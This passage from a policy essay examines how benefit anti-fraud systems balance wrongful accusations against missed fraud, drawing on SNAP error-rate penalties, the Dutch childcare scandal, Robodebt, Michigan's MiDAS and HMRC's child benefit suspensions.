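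Banks now have to fear false positives as well as missed launderers, but only for some customers. A gun dealer who loses an account can claim that the bank closed it because it disapproved of the business. A migrant flagged because payments home resemble laundering is also a false positive, but the order gives banks no new reason to avoid that mistake. Well-organised groups had made cases like the gun dealer's a political issue, much as AIDS activists did for patients awaiting new drugs.

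### The price of a payment error in food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps Americans with low incomes buy food. States decide who is eligible and how much they receive, but until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits. Under H.R. 1, a budget law of July 2025, most states will pay part of the cost from October 2027. Each state's share depends on its payment error rate, which includes both overpayments and underpayments. The national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion (US Department of Agriculture, 2026).

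The table combines the law's brackets with the number of states in each, from a Brookings chart. The bills assume a state that distributes $2 billion a year. States may use their 2026 rate instead, so some will change brackets.

| Payment error rate in fiscal 2025 | State's share | Yearly bill | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | $100 million | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | $200 million | 16 |
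| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | $300 million | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | Delayed | 0 in the first year | 6 and Washington, D.C. |

The last row exists because Congress gave the states with the worst records more time. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that Alaska, whose rate was over 23 percent, gets the delay. Maryland does not, because it had reduced its rate to 13.08 percent. The previous year's rate of 13.64 percent would have qualified.

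*What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, explains that reviewers in each state examine about 1,000 cases a year and compare what each household received with what it should have received, ignoring differences of up to $58 a month. They count both overpayments and underpayments, whether the household or the agency made the mistake. The rate does not measure fraud, and most of the errors are unintentional. It also leaves out households that the state refused, so wrongly refusing an eligible family does not count as a payment error, although underpaying that family by $100 a month would.

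The Food Research & Action Center (FRAC, 2026), an anti-hunger group, points out that a state could achieve a payment error rate of zero by refusing everyone. Under the new law, some states also save money when they wrongly refuse people. A state that pays 15 percent of benefits saves $30 a month by turning away a family entitled to $200 a month. Constraints such as federal access rules, lawsuits and voters still discourage wrongful refusals. But in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses that had rewarded states for good administration, including few wrongful refusals.

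The official measure of wrongful refusals, the case and procedural error rate, stood at 44.5 percent in fiscal 2023 and 43.81 percent in fiscal 2024. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that it also includes late or unclear letters and other procedural faults, so FRAC is wrong to treat the later figure as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly turned away. In fiscal 2023, the decision itself was wrong in 17 percent of the cases in which a state had refused, ended or suspended benefits. The measure also misses some people, as FRAC notes. If an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a correct refusal.

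Some states are responding with more paperwork and stricter proof of income. CBPP, a research group that opposes the change, reports in *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* that about 5.5 million people lost SNAP benefits in the year after the law passed. Average participation in fiscal 2026 was on course to fall by 4.5 million, compared with the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of 2.8 million. CBPP attributes the gap mainly to states trying to lower their error rates before the bills arrive. But the law also tightened work requirements and other eligibility rules, and the forecasters may have underestimated their effects. CBPP acknowledged in an earlier post, *Sharp Drop in Number of Children Receiving SNAP Food Assistance*, that it was uncertain which causes mattered most.

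Supporters of the charges also have a strong argument about incentives. A state that decides who gets money while someone else pays has little reason to check carefully. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Boccia and Turman (2026) urge Congress not to postpone the charges, because a delay would let states with high error rates go on passing the cost of their mistakes to federal taxpayers. States can also lower their rates by improving their administration. Maryland's payment error rate was 35.56 percent in 2022, according to the Maryland Department of Human Services' *Maryland Delivers Nation-Leading Turnaround in SNAP Payment Accuracy* (2026). Its case and procedural error rate in fiscal 2024 was 26.89 percent, well below the national figure, according to USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates* for that year. Most of Maryland's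 improvement had happened by then, before H.R. 1 passed, so the new charges cannot explain it.

Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) found in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* that chance alone will make states' bills swing considerably from year to year. The middle brackets are only two percentage points wide, and each state's rate comes from a small sample in which a few large errors count heavily. A state that wants to be safe therefore has to aim well below the next cutoff, which strengthens the incentive to refuse doubtful cases.

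### The case for strictness

An agency that fears only complaints from applicants may allow too many misses, which can be very costly. In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover. To get money out quickly, it let applicants certify their own eligibility, and for most of the first year they did not have to document their past work. The Department of Labor later estimated that 36 percent of the programme's spending was improper, a category that includes honest mistakes and missing paperwork as well as fraud. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraud alone had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion from all the pandemic unemployment programmes combined. Criminals often applied under stolen names, and some of the people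 whose names they used later needed benefits themselves.

Losses on this scale help explain why the federal government began treating missed fraud as a more serious error in 2026. President Trump announced a new National Fraud Enforcement Division in January, according to the Department of Justice's *About the National Fraud Enforcement Division*. The division supports a task force, chaired by Vice President JD Vance, that aims to eliminate fraud in federal benefit programmes.

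The White House's *Trump Administration’s Full-Scale War on Fraud* lists what the task force counted as its main successes up to late May. Some are results of completed cases, such as a guilty plea over $270 million in false claims. Many others are actions officials took on suspicion. They suspended 447 hospices and 23 home health agencies in Los Angeles, and halted nearly $260 million in Medicaid payments to Minnesota. They also stopped enrolling new hospices in Medicare nationwide, which amounts to flagging every applicant. The list also includes 562,000 "fraudulent or delinquent" pandemic loans referred for collection, a total that combines loans to criminals with loans to business owners who had fallen behind on repayments.

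Acting on suspicion can be reasonable, because the government rarely recovers money once a fraudster has it, and officials can lift a suspension if they were wrong. But a few months without payment may close an honest hospice, and its patients would have to find care elsewhere. The White House publishes dollar amounts and the numbers of suspensions and charges, but not how many providers investigators later cleared. Suspending an honest hospice therefore adds to the published total just as stopping a fraud does.

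## How did anti-fraud systems come to accuse people who owed nothing?

In the 2010s, authorities in the Netherlands, Australia and the American state of Michigan demanded money back from benefit claimants on evidence that could not show they owed it. The Dutch and Michigan authorities did this to tens of thousands of people, and the Australian government to hundreds of thousands. All three wanted to recover money lost to fraud and error, and all three left it largely to the accused to find the mistake and prove it. Only the Dutch authorities used a model that learned from data, and even there officials did much of the harm by applying fixed rules. The Australian and Michigan systems used rules simple enough to check with a pocket calculator.

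### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and those with the lowest incomes get the most. The national tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and settles the exact amount later. *Unprecedented injustice*, the Dutch House of Representatives' 2020 inquiry report, traces part of the problem to the law behind the allowance. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, proposed a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that an office with so many payments to make had to apply the rules mechanically. Until 2011 the office's computers were also so poor that it sometimes checked a claim five years after paying it.

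In spring 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing benefit and healthcare allowance. The gang had not claimed childcare allowance, but the same office paid all three. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible, visited the office and told its staff that "enough is enough". Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a new committee of ministers that called for a hard line on fraud across government. Weekers told parliament that stricter checks might affect law-abiding people, but the only harm he mentioned was a longer wait for their money, which was one of the milder effects of a false positive.

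The finance ministry also set a financial target. From 2013 its "business case" gave the benefits office €25 million a year for extra checks, and the office had to save the same amount each year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Refusing an honest application would have helped to meet the target as much as refusing a fraudulent one, unless someone successfully challenged the refusal. In late 2018, so that the office could deliver its savings, managers moved staff to checks from handling parents' objections, which was the work most likely to uncover false positives. On her second day, a new director had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

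The office used a risk-classification model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and it used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. If foreign applicants had made more mistakes in the past, such a model could give an honest foreign applicant a higher risk score than an honest Dutch applicant with the same paperwork. Foreigners would then make up more of the false positives, even if the same threshold applied to everyone. The link between political pressure and the use of nationality is only inferred, because parliament had left risk profiles out of the inquiry's remit.

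The model picked applications for staff to examine by hand, but many of the worst-treated families came to the benefits office's attention through their childcare agency. In August 2013 the tax authority set up a team known as CAF to pursue "facilitators", people who organise fraud by others, such as the owner of a childcare agency that files false claims. The team found agencies through tips from staff or municipal health inspectors. If it suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop the allowances of all the agency's clients and demand many documents from each family.

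In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, a senior tax official, told colleagues that about 80 percent of the clients in such a group were "bad" and 20 percent "good". He later testified that these figures were assumptions, which he had meant as a warning that innocent people would suffer. The head of the tax authority accepted the approach anyway.

Under the rule for the best threshold, the 80 percent figure would justify stopping everyone's payments if officials knew nothing else about the group and a wrongful stop was less than four times as bad as a missed fraud. If only 5 percent of the group were guilty, stopping everyone's payments would be justified only if one missed fraud was worse than 19 wrongful stops. Nobody had measured the real share. Officials could also have checked each family's records before stopping its money, which would have taken longer but given them evidence about individuals.

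That same month, a management team at the tax authority lowered the standard for stopping a benefit from "serious" doubt to "reasonable" doubt. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the benefits office at the time, testified in 2020 that the team did this because staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud, which he believed was very widespread. His testimony is unusually direct evidence that pressure lowered a threshold, although it is one official's recollection of events more than six years earlier. The team made the change even though Weekers had resigned only weeks before, after a new rule on bank accounts delayed many people's payments and caused an outcry.

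The "all or nothing" rule mostly determined what happened to families after a flag. Suppose a family had received €10,000 in a year and had failed to pay €500 of the childcare costs that parents must cover themselves. The office demanded the full €10,000 back, although a proportionate demand would have been €500. It did the same over a missing signature. It also refused a personal repayment plan to parents it judged guilty of malice or gross negligence, so this family might have had to repay about €417 a month for two years. Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for such plans on those grounds, often because a parent had been late reporting that childcare had stopped.

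The rule made every false positive far more damaging. According to the formula for the best threshold, the office should then have required stronger evidence before acting, but in 2014 it required weaker evidence instead.

The benefits office chose to demand all-or-nothing repayment, though the law did not require it. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the office to judge each case on its merits and saw room for partial repayment. He called the strict approach only "arguable". The office chose it because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and the Council of State upheld the practice. Officials then took the court's rulings to mean they had almost no room for anything milder. The office had made its choice before 2013, so the Bulgarian affair cannot have caused it, but the affair led to more checks, which exposed more families to the rule.

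No reliable error rate exists for these fraud investigations. By a common estimate, the tax authority wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters, but nobody has compared that number with a count of all the families it investigated and a finding for each. In the CAF 11 case, the office stopped the allowances of about 300 parents who used one childminding agency, and investigators then found no evidence of fraud at the agency. CAF investigations of childcare agencies hardly ever led to prosecutions.

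Several groups could see parts of the problem. Parents wrote to ministers about the size of the repayments. Civil servants warned in 2013 and 2014 that full repayment was harsh, but the tax authority and the social affairs ministry could not agree on changing it. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on CAF 11 in August 2017. A month later Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, told parliament there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, at first believed that CAF 11 was an isolated case. Parents who objected faced long delays, and their objections were not reviewed independently of the official who had first decided against them.

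The Council of State reversed its position in October 2019, and the cabinet introduced proportionate repayment that December. Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In 2024 a second inquiry, by the Dutch House of Representatives, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), which concluded that all three branches of the state had failed. The cabinet and parliament had made bad laws and failed to correct them, the agencies had acted unlawfully, and the courts had not protected people. The report also found that members of parliament and journalists had pushed for the tough policy, and that the business cases had rewarded agencies for finding more fraud even where there was none. Members of parliament wrote the report, which makes its criticism of parliament somewhat more credible.

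The two inquiries support the conclusion that ministers demanded more action against fraud, approved its financing and received warnings about large repayments, but not that they ordered the persecution of innocent parents. Weekers and Wiebes both testified that they did not know about the group stops or how readily officials found gross negligence, and the records do not show that officials told them. The link between politics and stricter enforcement is well documented, but officials chose the particular methods while under pressure.

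### Compensation and the swing back

In 2020 the cabinet decided to compensate the victims, so the state had to sort parents it had treated unjustly from those it had not. In this new screening, a false positive was a payment to someone who was not a victim, and a miss was a victim the state turned away.

The government at first expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people received compensation. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the scheme and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If these sources are right, at most about 55 percent of the people compensated were victims, and the wrong payments came to at least €600 million, since each parent received at least €30,000.

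The dispute is about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their allowances. The government had decided that failing to do so was a sign of bias, and it compensated parents who said they had received no letter. Officials warned from the start that the tax authority's records showed letters to many of these parents. According to NRC's sources, the politicians in charge knew of the records but blocked their use because they feared accusations that the state was treating citizens unfairly again. Government auditors concluded in 2026 that the records were accurate.

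The ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that people involved had widely assumed the records were incomplete, so it had chosen to believe the parents. It added that nobody could say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. Giving parents the benefit of the doubt was reasonable after the state had spent years refusing it. But the ministry made that choice without testing its assumption about the letters, just as the tax authority had never tested its figure of 80 percent.

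The extra cases that this generosity let in also helped to delay compensation for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The cabinet does not plan to find out how much it wrongly paid or to reclaim it. In September 2026 the minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, said that one of the main organisations handling claims was completing about 300 a month, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). She said it needed to reach 675 a month to make offers to everyone entitled by the end of 2027.

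Pressure for stricter checks has since returned. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) reports that a court found that a family who had received almost €700,000 in compensation had not, with hindsight, been a victim of the benefits scandal. A September motion by member of parliament Ceulemans, *Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie* (2026), called for an immediate end to compensation paid without prior checks.

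This history only partly fits the cycle Hammond predicted, in which the victims of one error push a threshold one way and anger about the opposite error pushes it back. The swing towards leniency happened in a compensation scheme as well as in the fraud checks that had caused the harm. A government can tolerate many false positives in one programme and few in another at the same time.

### Robodebt in Australia

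Australia's Robodebt scheme began with a search for budget savings. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, said the country needed a "strong welfare cop on the beat", according to the World Socialist Web Site (2023), a fierce critic of the scheme. Officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, proposed to recover past overpayments by comparing what people had told the department with their tax records. In the May 2015 budget, the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years through a package of measures that included the scheme.

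The central flaw was a fixed rule called income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights and assumed the person had earned that amount in each one.

A simplified example shows how averaging created debts. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims A$500 a fortnight for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads her income over all 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight while she was out of work. Over those 13 fortnights, the scheme would calculate a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves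 AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* describes a 10 percent recovery fee, which would bring her bill to A$6,435.

Averaging annual earnings across fortnights gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. People who claim benefits for part of a year seldom have steady earnings, so the method was least reliable for the people the department applied it to. An annual total cannot show when somebody earned the money, so more data would not have helped.

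Robodebt differed from earlier comparisons of tax and welfare records in its lack of human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, could ask employers for pay records, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016 the automated scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and staffing no longer limited how many people the department could pursue.

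The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The department wrote to people asking them to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply or could not find their old payslips, it used the average. Some alleged debts dated back to the 2010–11 financial year. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, described people who had spent years "trying to prove they owed nothing".

The courts have established that the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019 (Jenkins, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*, 2021). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). A wider count by SBS includes about 794,000 debts and 526,000 recipients.

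Some recipients had probably been overpaid, though not necessarily by the amount in the letter, so none of these numbers is a count of people who owed nothing. The government withdrew the debts because it had no lawful basis for them. It did not work out what each person owed, so the scheme's precision remains unknown, even though its method was plainly unsound.

Government lawyers and officials saw the legal problem before the scheme started. In early 2015 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, repeatedly warned that averaging might require a change in the law. According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, Morrison signed a document that February which mentioned that legislation might be needed, and he agreed that officials should develop the proposal. The version that reached cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging.

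Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts, rejected averaging in numerous cases while the scheme kept running. The tribunal did not routinely publish these decisions, and each one settled only one person's debt. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, a senior official misled the office about the legal problem. Stuart Robert, a later minister, publicly defended the scheme with figures on the accuracy of its debts. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the official inquiry's finding that he knew the figures could not be right.

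A legal challenge finally stopped the practice after several years of public criticism had failed to, perhaps because criticism, unlike an adverse judgment, did not threaten the savings. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone, and it conceded in the Federal Court that such debts had no proper legal basis.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission calling it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". There is direct evidence that politics shaped the scheme. According to The Canberra Times, the commission found that the proposal was rushed to cabinet without proper scrutiny in a drive for savings. APRA's official summary, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), repeats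 the commission's finding that public servants had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

Responsibility for averaging itself is harder to divide. Officials devised the method and concealed it from cabinet. Morrison testified that they had told him averaging was an established practice, but the commission rejected this as untrue. It referred him and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which made no finding of corruption against him, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* states that Mark Withnell intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption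 commission did not refer either for prosecution because their admissions to it could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that departments document the assumptions and data behind any savings they promise from enforcement, and give them to the finance department to test. It also recommended publishing the rules of automated systems for independent experts to examine, and giving a public body the power to audit those systems. It proposed restoring a six-year limit on recovering old debts, so that people would not have to find older payslips. The measures the government announced in response in November 2023 included more staff in the benefits service, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

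In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. The judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), lists "ministerial incompetence" among the subjects of the case. SBS News (2026), reporting on the court's approval, puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government had demanded but never collected. In September 2026 Parliament passed a law to protect the payouts from benefit income tests, because some recipients could otherwise have lost benefits (*Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, OPAX, 2026).

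### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, under Governor Rick Snyder, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began handling claims with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which replaced an ageing computer system and could find fraud automatically. The recession had left the state's unemployment fund owing the federal government billions of dollars, and in 2011 the legislature had cut the maximum period of benefits from 26 weeks to 20. These facts suggest political and financial pressure for tougher enforcement. The evidence that this pressure caused the agency to automate fraud findings is limited to timing and incentives, without testimony like that obtained by the Dutch and Australian inquiries.

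For almost two years, MiDAS could flag a claimant and find her guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The system searched for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It could also spread a claimant's earnings evenly over three months, which created false discrepancies, as averaging did in Australia. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information.

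The claimant had ten days to answer. The agency often sent the questions to an online account that she had stopped using when her benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. If she did not reply, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. Fraud requires intent, and failing to open a message is very weak evidence of intent, since honest people and fraudsters alike ignore old accounts. Like Robodebt, MiDAS used a fixed procedure rather than a model trained on past cases to recognise fraud.

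When the agency found fraud, it could demand repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, with interest at 12 percent, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. A person with a $1,000 overpayment would owe $1,000 if the agency considered it an honest mistake and $5,000 if it found fraud. Some people faced demands as high as $187,000. Wrongly accused claimants lost their homes or went bankrupt.

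The best-known error figure comes from the agency's own review. In late 2016 it reported that 20,965 of the 22,427 automatic fraud findings it had re-examined, or 93 percent, did not involve fraud, which is about 14 wrongful accusations for every correct one. The 93 percent includes people who had made an innocent mistake and still owed some money.

A fuller review in 2017 reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 automatic findings it covered, about 34,000 cases. It also reversed 44 percent of the 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. The lower rate suggests that human involvement helped, although the agency may have sent staff different kinds of case. But a reversal rate of 44 percent also shows that people can give little protection when they work from the same poor evidence and under the same rules.

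These figures do not measure how much fraud MiDAS missed, because the agency reviewed only people the system had accused. How well MiDAS distinguished fraudulent claims from honest ones is therefore unknown, but far too few of its accusations were correct for a system that imposed penalties without a further check.

Lawyers for the unemployed and the judges who heard their appeals could see that many findings had no evidence behind them. Claimants who had never seen the questionnaire often learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, usually after the deadline to appeal had passed. The agency had the records to measure its error rate, but it had a financial reason not to. Penalties and interest went into a fund that it could use for its own administration, and the balance rose from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Some of that money came from employers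 who had paid their contributions late, so the growth doesn't measure how much false accusations brought in. But the agency did gain from findings of fraud, while claimants paid for the wrong ones.

Under pressure from the federal government, the agency stopped making fraud findings without human review in August 2015. In early 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to review the old cases, and by August of that year it had refunded about $21 million. Claimants also wanted compensation for harm a refund could not undo. The state fought their claim for years, until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million.

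## Can the balance of errors change without anyone deciding it?

In 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit payments to about 14,000 families who were entitled to them. The balance of errors shifted because of a staffing problem and a change in the data that nobody noticed at first. There is no evidence that a minister asked HMRC to accept more wrongful suspensions, and no official formally weighed them against the fraud they might prevent. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the UK Parliament.

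HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and it may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. Overpayments cost about £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 percent of spending. A common cause is families moving abroad without telling HMRC, so it asked the Home Office to search airline passenger data for claimants who seemed to have left. The Home Office warned that the data alone could not show where anyone lived. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the data include people who never boarded. The search also covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned.

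### The pilot

Between March and December 2024, HMRC tested the method on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff checked them against Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and dropped those who seemed to have a continuing job in the UK. This check removed 12 percent of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. Those who did not reply lost the benefit.

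HMRC found that 2,245 of the claimants whose payments it had suspended, or 61 percent, were ineligible. The other 1,411 were eligible families. The ineligible claimants made up 54 percent of all the matches HMRC had investigated, including those that the employment check removed. HMRC took the high share of ineligible claimants as support for suspending payments before asking questions. It projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects.

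### What changed before the rollout

HMRC had planned to run the wider scheme with experienced compliance staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing. When their arrival was delayed, it used temporary staff. The employment check takes judgement, because a payroll record may show a pension or a job with an international employer. HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy staff moved it to the end of the enquiry, after the family's payments would have stopped.

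The same workshop lengthened the form from 14 questions to 73 for people who had travelled to most European countries. Staff wanted the extra information to confirm claims that were valid under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but they did not test the form or consult HMRC's customer service specialists. HMRC believes most of the claimants it investigated received the long version.

The period covered by the travel data also grew, from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. HMRC told the auditors that nobody had planned this. The share of claimants matched had stayed about the same, so HMRC discovered the change only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made some absurd matches more likely, such as matching a parent whose long absence had ended before the child was born.

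An internal audit later found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. Nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes or considered how much risk of error HMRC was willing to accept. A cross-government board had reviewed the scheme, but its remit covered data sharing, not what HMRC did with the results. HMRC didn't tell the board about the workshop's decisions before the scheme received final approval in July 2025. The board had therefore judged the scheme on results from a pilot that included a safeguard HMRC had already decided to move.

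### The first rollout

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025 and suspended payments in each case. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who missed her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. Another woman was in intensive care with sepsis when she was due to fly to Portugal.

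The method worked worst in Northern Ireland, where many people fly home through Dublin and cross a land border that leaves no travel record. Of the 826 claimants HMRC investigated there, 744 (90 percent) were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the pilot had missed the problem because it included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. But 140 cases would have been enough to reveal an error rate anywhere near that high if someone had counted them separately. The employment check may also have hidden the problem by clearing many of these families before HMRC opened an enquiry.

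By April 2026, HMRC had found 38 percent of the suspended claimants ineligible, compared with 61 percent in the pilot. If it had checked employment first, it would not have suspended the 5,327 families it later cleared through that check, and about 49 percent of those suspended would have been ineligible. The missing check therefore accounts for a little under half of the fall from the pilot's rate.

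The auditors' own comparison is 54 percent in the pilot against 38 percent in the rollout. Both figures count families cleared by the employment check, so moving the check cannot explain the gap. HMRC attributes the gap to its decision, after calls from claimants increased, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. Some ineligible claimants may therefore have kept their benefit. The longer data period may also have produced weaker matches, but nobody has separated these effects.

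In signal detection terms, HMRC reduced discrimination when it gave up evidence that had distinguished emigrants from people with jobs in the UK. It did not decide to act on a lower probability of fraud, but it went on suspending everyone who remained on the list. For each ineligible claimant it found, it suspended about 0.6 eligible families in the pilot and about 1.6 in the rollout. HMRC had suspended people immediately from the start of the pilot, as it did in similar small schemes, and it took the pilot's success rate as confirmation that this was justified. It did not reconsider the practice when it moved a check on which that rate partly depended.

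### Why the published error rates disagree

HMRC's figures for the same group of families changed several times. In November 2025 it reported that 3,673 families, or 15 percent, had proved eligible. The eligible share was 63 percent in its figures for the end of that month and 71 percent in those for the end of December, when only 5 percent were confirmed as ineligible. In March 2026 HMRC corrected its figures to about 13,700 eligible and 9,600 ineligible. The table compares the figures it first published with the corrected series that its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, sent to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September (Marks (2026)).

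| End of month | Eligible, first published | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected | Still open, corrected | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
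| July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

Part of the discrepancy came from a recording error. HMRC had included cases it had assessed but never opened as enquiries, according to a summary of its March letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The December count of eligible families was about 4,200 too high.

Timing explains the rest. Eligible families had good reason to reply quickly, while people who had emigrated often didn't reply at all, so HMRC closed the eligible cases first. Even in the corrected series, only 8 percent of the cases closed by December were ineligible. Two months later the share was 41 percent. Critics who took the 5 percent published in January as the scheme's success rate were badly wrong. HMRC was also badly wrong when, according to The Detail, it told the Cabinet Office in mid-November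 that it still expected to find about 64 percent ineligible.

The June audit's figure for April is 38 percent, while HMRC's is 40 percent, because the auditors counted 507 cases as undecided. HMRC had found these claimants ineligible, then reopened their cases when they asked for a review. The National Audit Office wrote in its press summary that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. That number seems to leave out the 5,327 whom the late employment check cleared, although HMRC had suspended their payments too.

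A screening system's error rate is therefore unreliable until nearly all the cases are closed, and it should be reported with the number of cases still open. The rate also depends on what counts as proof. In January Marks told the committee that people with open enquiries had not answered letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Most of the findings of ineligibility came in the following two months, so many of them probably rest on a failure to reply. Some of those people may have been eligible, and some who confirmed their eligibility by telephone may not have been, so the true share could be above or below 39 percent.

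### £60 million saved and £3,200 paid out

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, or roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claimant. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. That averages £63 per recipient, or about 22 pence for each family whose payments HMRC had wrongly suspended.

If HMRC had compared only these two sums and applied the formula for the best threshold, it would have suspended anyone with more than about a 1 in 28,000 chance of being ineligible. Staff time made mistakes more expensive than that, since HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. But by its own accounts, HMRC still had very little financial reason to avoid wrongful suspensions. The projected return of 14 to 1 compared the fraud and error prevented with HMRC's own spending, and left out any cost to claimants. The scheme could have lost three-quarters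 of its savings and still met the government's usual standard.

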